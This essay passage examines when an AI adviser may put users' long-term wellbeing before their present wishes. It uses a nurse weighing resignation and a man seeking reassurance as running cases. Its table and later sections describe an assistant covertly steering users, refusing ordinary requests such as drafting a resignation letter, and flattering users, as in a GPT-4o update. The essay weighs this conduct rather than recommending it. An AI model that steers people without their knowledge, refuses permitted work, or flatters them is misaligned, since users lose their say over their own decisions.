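By these criteria, the mentor has done nothing wrong if the nurse argues with him, tries the class and comes to endorse the taste herself. The criteria work less well when influence succeeds completely, as with the gloomy adviser's nurse, who has no regrets because her standards have fallen. Sharma and colleagues found no actual case of value distortion in their 1.5 million conversations, but they don't treat this as reassuring. They could detect only regret that a user expressed in the same conversation, and people may take years to realise that their values have been distorted. They also had no confirmed case to test their classifier on.

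Their guidelines contain another check that doesn't depend on regret. An adviser who says "Take the job because you said you value stability" is using the nurse's own value. One who says "Take the job because it pays more" has added a value, unless she has said pay is her priority. A developer could have a grader look for such additions in every transcript. The grader would flag the gloomy adviser for deciding how much enjoyment she should expect from work. The mentor could pass by asking her whether she wants to find out if she could love a difficult class. The grader would probably miss the kind of shift that Rahman and colleagues measured, which may come from many small choices of emphasis and would show up only in a randomised comparison of assistants.

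## When an adviser may put long-term interests before present wishes

An adviser can go against someone's present wishes without adding any values of its own. Suppose the nurse said in March that she wouldn't give notice until she had a place on a teaching course. In June, after a terrible night shift and still without a place, she asks the assistant to write her resignation letter. The assistant could write the letter or try to protect her March plan.

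Paternalism means interfering with another person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. An assistant that refuses to help the nurse forge a reference isn't being paternalistic, because it is protecting other people. A warning she asked for isn't paternalistic either, because she consented to it.

### Informing, challenging, steering and refusing

An adviser can put long-term interests first in four ways. The table applies them to the nurse and to a man whose girlfriend has stopped making plans with him. Every few nights he asks the assistant whether she still loves him.

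| What the adviser does | The nurse | The man |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Tells her how long her notice period is and what she would live on | Tells him that nobody can read her feelings from a short text message |
| Challenges | Reminds her of her plan in March and asks what has changed | Points out that he has asked nine times and that the comfort lasts about two days |
| Steers | Dwells on the mortgage so that she drops the idea | Makes its replies duller so that he stops asking |
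| Refuses | Won't write the letter | Won't discuss the relationship any more |

Informing and challenging leave the decision with the person. Steering may feel gentler than refusing, but it is harder to defend because people can't object to what they haven't noticed. If the assistant refuses to write the letter, the nurse knows it has refused and can write her own in five minutes. But a refusal does more harm to someone who has nobody else to ask.

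The boundaries aren't sharp. Any adviser has to decide which facts to mention first, and a challenge becomes pressure if the assistant repeats it every time the nurse opens the chat. When the assistant declines to tell the man that his girlfriend definitely loves him, it is being honest rather than paternalistic, because it doesn't know whether she does.

Overriding people for their own good makes sense only if the adviser knows better than they do what is good for them. An assistant has little reason to think it knows better than the nurse, because forecasts of individual lives are weak and she may come to value different things. It has better evidence about the man's habit, which is visible in the conversations. It can fairly challenge that habit, but it shouldn't predict a break-up, because it has heard only his side.

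### A mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode that aims at long-term wellbeing and that users would switch on themselves. They do not test such a mode.

Users would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. In June, the concierge would write the nurse's resignation letter. The collaborator might ask whether she wants to leave the ward, the hospital or the profession. The coach would remind her of her plan and explain why resigning now looks like a mistake. The coach would have to base its objection on her stated goals or on evidence, keep it short, and avoid moralising. She could overrule the coach, change her goal or choose a different role for the assistant.

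According to Anderson and colleagues, today's assistants act as a compliant concierge by default, even when people want something else. The right role can also change partway through a conversation. An assistant in their mode would therefore watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, lost sleep, and reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. With the man, it would first slow down, name the pattern and ask whether he wanted it to take a different role. It would suggest outside help only if that didn't work.

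They also want companies to disclose what each mode is optimised for, and to repeat the same tests after every major update to check whether the model has become more agreeable.

Much of this would be useful even if nobody could measure long-term wellbeing. An adviser can offer the nurse a choice of roles or explain its objections without forecasting her life at 39. Training an adviser to improve long-term wellbeing, however, depends on the uncertain early signals.

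### Four objections to the mode

Some people think ordinary preference training is the better default because it produces assistants that most users like, while an assistant concerned with their long-term wellbeing could seem intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that the default can stay because the coaching mode is optional. This avoids the intrusion but limits the benefit, because a man who wants reassurance at midnight is unlikely to choose a coaching mode. The default assistant could suggest it after his ninth request, but it would have to be changed to notice the pattern.

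Critics also doubt that anyone can measure long-term outcomes without intrusive data collection. Anderson and colleagues agree that this is difficult. They would collect as little data as possible, only from people who opt in, and would evaluate the mode with this data before training on it. They add that companies already train on engagement and retention, and that nobody checks how this can affect people's lives in the long run. That is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't make long-term outcomes easier to measure.

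Letting people opt in makes a coach's effects harder to measure, because people who choose a coach probably differ from those who don't. A developer could randomly assign volunteers to a coach or an ordinary assistant, but the result would apply only to people willing to volunteer.

A third objection is that any wellbeing target imposes someone's values. Anderson and colleagues rely on users being able to choose the mode, see its reasons and leave it. They concede that these safeguards don't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen design still influence people. For example, few users would feel comfortable picking the concierge if a menu described the coach as "for people who are serious about their future".

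This objection applies less to the roles than to the training. A coach that holds the nurse to her plan in March is using her own values, but one trained to raise life satisfaction scores might push her towards a comfortable job when she would rather have a harder one that meant more to her. Switching on a mode labelled "long-term wellbeing" wouldn't mean she had agreed to that measure of it, so the company should tell her which measure it uses.

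Finally, companies might get the same benefit from better product design, such as role buttons, reminders and different instructions, without changing how they train the model. Design is quicker to change and easier to govern than training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would keep undermining these changes.

The evidence is mixed. In Kelley and Riedl's ten-round test, an adviser instructed to serve a person's long-term goal increasingly gave way as the simulated user insisted. However, in *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model found and fixed gaps in GPT-4o's replies, and raters judged the edited replies less focused on pleasing the person, even without retraining GPT-4o. The ratings of the original replies came from an earlier study. The study also tested only single replies, so the improvement might not last through ten rounds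 of pressure.

### The kind of adviser people want

Three of the four researchers who proposed the opt-in mode also worked on *When AI Gives Advice*, which includes a survey suggesting that few people would choose a coach. Kumar and colleagues asked 148 undergraduates to imagine messaging a chatbot about a personal problem and to rank a structured coach or counsellor, a warm friend, and an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT.

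Only a minority of students chose the coach, whether they trusted AI a lot or a little. Those who trusted it more leaned towards the friend, and those who trusted it less preferred the ordinary chatbot. The coach was most popular among students with middling wellbeing and less popular among the happiest. Students expected a coach to be professional and focused on goals, and a friend to be warm and playful, but they wanted both to listen and acknowledge their feelings.

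The students came from one university and didn't use any of the three chatbots for the survey. A 34-year-old with a mortgage and a career decision to make might be keener on a coach. Kumar and colleagues also point out that giving people what they want isn't the same as improving their wellbeing. Still, the survey suggests that most people would ignore a coach if a company offered one, and that the coach should listen before it objects.

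Kumar and colleagues recruited 161 people with jobs such as teaching, counselling and human resources to judge replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. The raters, who didn't know who had written each reply, ranked those from GPT-4o and GPT-5, both now superseded, above the most popular human reply. The gap widened when the raters considered how much each reply would help over several months.

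In a second study, with 49 raters and a different set of replies, a human reply edited by a model most often ranked highest for overall effectiveness, but an edited GPT-4o reply did best for long-term benefit. A developer could therefore change what training rewards, with little extra work, by asking judges to think further ahead. The judges would still only be predicting long-term benefit, though, and nobody checked whether any of the advice improved anyone's self-discipline.

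### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their assistants should look beyond immediate approval without taking over people's decisions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, says Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Claude can voice concerns but should then respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. In the nurse's case, Claude would probably challenge the decision once and then help with the letter.

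Askell and colleagues consider it acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. The nurse would probably be happy to have an assistant draft her letters, but the man might not endorse asking the same question every few nights. Claude could keep supporting him while showing that it wants him to have other people to turn to. Askell and colleagues also think excessive caution does real harm, and admit that it is hard to balance a user's wellbeing against their autonomy.

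OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, on 29 October 2026. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the new version is based on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being open and honest, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

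*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that comes closest to the nurse's case. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond if they had more time or saw facts they have overlooked, for example before sending an angry email. It can raise these points, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. So even if the model could perfectly predict what the nurse will want at 39, it wouldn't be entitled to act on that prediction now.

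Anthropic asks Claude to care about a person's flourishing and use its judgement, while OpenAI ties its models more closely to what the person intends. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Respecting individual choice is itself a value that some people don't share. A critique of Anthropic's constitution in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the constitution's ethics Western because they treat the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. If the nurse thinks her whole family should decide whether she changes career, an adviser that keeps asking what she herself wants is pushing her to decide as an individual.

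Askell and colleagues say that Claude may not always live up to these aims, and Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new rules. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when the April 2025 update led GPT-4o to flatter its users. OpenAI also tracks whether people return to ChatGPT, but their return doesn't show whether ChatGPT has helped them choose for themselves.

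To test Anthropic's standard for reliance, someone would have to ask users later whether they endorse how much they relied on Claude. The closest measurements fall well short of that, because Sharma and colleagues looked only within single conversations and the UK trial ended after three weeks.

### Acting without knowing her future values

An adviser can help the nurse without predicting what she will value at 39. It can suggest steps she can reverse, as Ullmann-Margalit recommended for big decisions. If her hospital allows it, the nurse could take unpaid leave instead of resigning, or cut her hours and work part of the week as a teaching assistant. She would lose some income, but she could go back.

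A reversible step doesn't necessarily teach her anything. If she puts off her application for a year and stays on the ward, she keeps her options open but learns nothing about classrooms. A good trial is one that could change her mind, and the adviser can ask her to write down beforehand what result would change it.

Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how much it reveals. Suppose the nurse rates staying at 6. She would rate retraining at 9 if teaching suited her and 2 if it didn't, and she thinks these are equally likely. A month as a teaching assistant would be equivalent to losing 0.5 points.

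- Staying: 6
- Retraining now: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5
- A trial that is always right: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 = 7
- A trial that is right 70% of the time: 0.5 × 6.9 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 = 5.95

In the last line, 6.9 is the value of retraining after an encouraging month (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2). The perfect trial is clearly worthwhile, but the less reliable one is slightly worse than staying put. She could also lose the opportunity to retrain while she waits, and if the probability of that is above two-thirds, even a perfect trial isn't worthwhile.

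All these scores are the nurse's present guesses. She could correct her guess about how tiring the work is by spending a month in a school, but she wouldn't learn what she will care about after five years or how much that should count now.

Caution can rule out some options or make them more likely to fail. A woman of 41 who is unsure about having a child can't try parenthood and then undo it, and if she waits two years, she may no longer be able to conceive. Someone who marries but keeps a flat ready in case the marriage fails may damage the marriage. If the nurse works weekend nights throughout her teaching course to keep her old job open, she may fail from exhaustion and wrongly conclude that she can't teach.

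An adviser that always recommends a small step is therefore not neutral. Levitt's coin-toss experiment suggests that undecided people may already be too cautious about major changes, and Gilbert and Ebert found that people can grow fonder of a choice they can't reverse. The adviser should tell the nurse what they could lose by waiting and mention any deadlines.

The man could ask his girlfriend whether she wants to go away with him in August. He would learn more from her answer than from another reply by an assistant that has never met her. Asking might also bring on the break-up he dreads, and the assistant should warn him.

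The adviser can also describe how life turned out for a range of people who made the same choice, including former nurses who went back to the wards. This might alert the nurse to outcomes she hadn't considered. But there may be few people much like her, those who dropped out may be missing from the records, and one vivid story of regret could influence her more than it should.

Finally, the adviser can ask people in advance what they want to be held to. In March, it could have asked the nurse what to do if she wanted to resign after a bad shift. She might have told it to remind her of the plan and wait until morning before writing her resignation letter. If it did so in June, it would be acting with her consent.

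Such an agreement lets her earlier self overrule her later one, and the earlier self may be wrong. For example, the ward might have become unsafe by June. The agreement should therefore have an end date, cover only reminders and short delays, and allow her to cancel. Immediate cancellation would leave nothing to restrain her at three in the morning, but with no way to cancel she would lose control of her own assistant. One compromise is to have cancellations take effect the next day.

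### Consent and privacy over several years

An assistant needs records of earlier conversations to remind the nurse of her plan or to notice that the man is making his ninth request. To ask her at 39 how things turned out, a developer would also need to keep her contact details and her permission for five years. In that time she might change her email address or withdraw her permission, and the company might get a new owner.

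Ticking one box at 34 is weak consent to all this. A developer could ask separately whether it may store her conversation, contact her again, use her answers to evaluate advisers, and use them for training. Training needs its own permission because a developer can delete a stored answer when she asks, but can't easily remove its influence from a trained model.

Permission could also lapse unless she renews it each year, which would protect people who have forgotten they signed up. But if disappointed people are less likely to renew, the results will look too good. The developer could ask one short question with each renewal request to learn at least a little about people who are about to leave.

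Keeping less data protects people but limits what a developer can learn. To find out whether the assistant was right about a teacher's evenings, the developer needs to know only what the teacher expected and what happened. It could save one sentence that she has approved and delete the rest of the conversation, but then nobody could judge whether the original advice was sound. She could keep the full conversation on her own device and decide later whether to share it.

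The records also contain information about people who never agreed to take part, such as the nurse's husband and the man's girlfriend. Removing their names may not protect their privacy if other details identify them.

An adviser can also repeat private details where they don't belong. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example based on the new Model Spec. A user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants, having told it in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant. ChatGPT should not mention the pregnancy. As the years pass, people are more likely to forget what they have disclosed. At 39, the nurse might ask for help with a letter to her old hospital and not remember that she once told the assistant how much she disliked her ward manager.

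Even a follow-up question can do harm. "Are you glad you left nursing?" could make someone doubt the decision if it arrives during a bad week, and a man might get a cheerful message about his relationship just after his girlfriend has moved out. People should be able to choose which subjects a developer may ask about and when, and to stop the messages without giving a reason.
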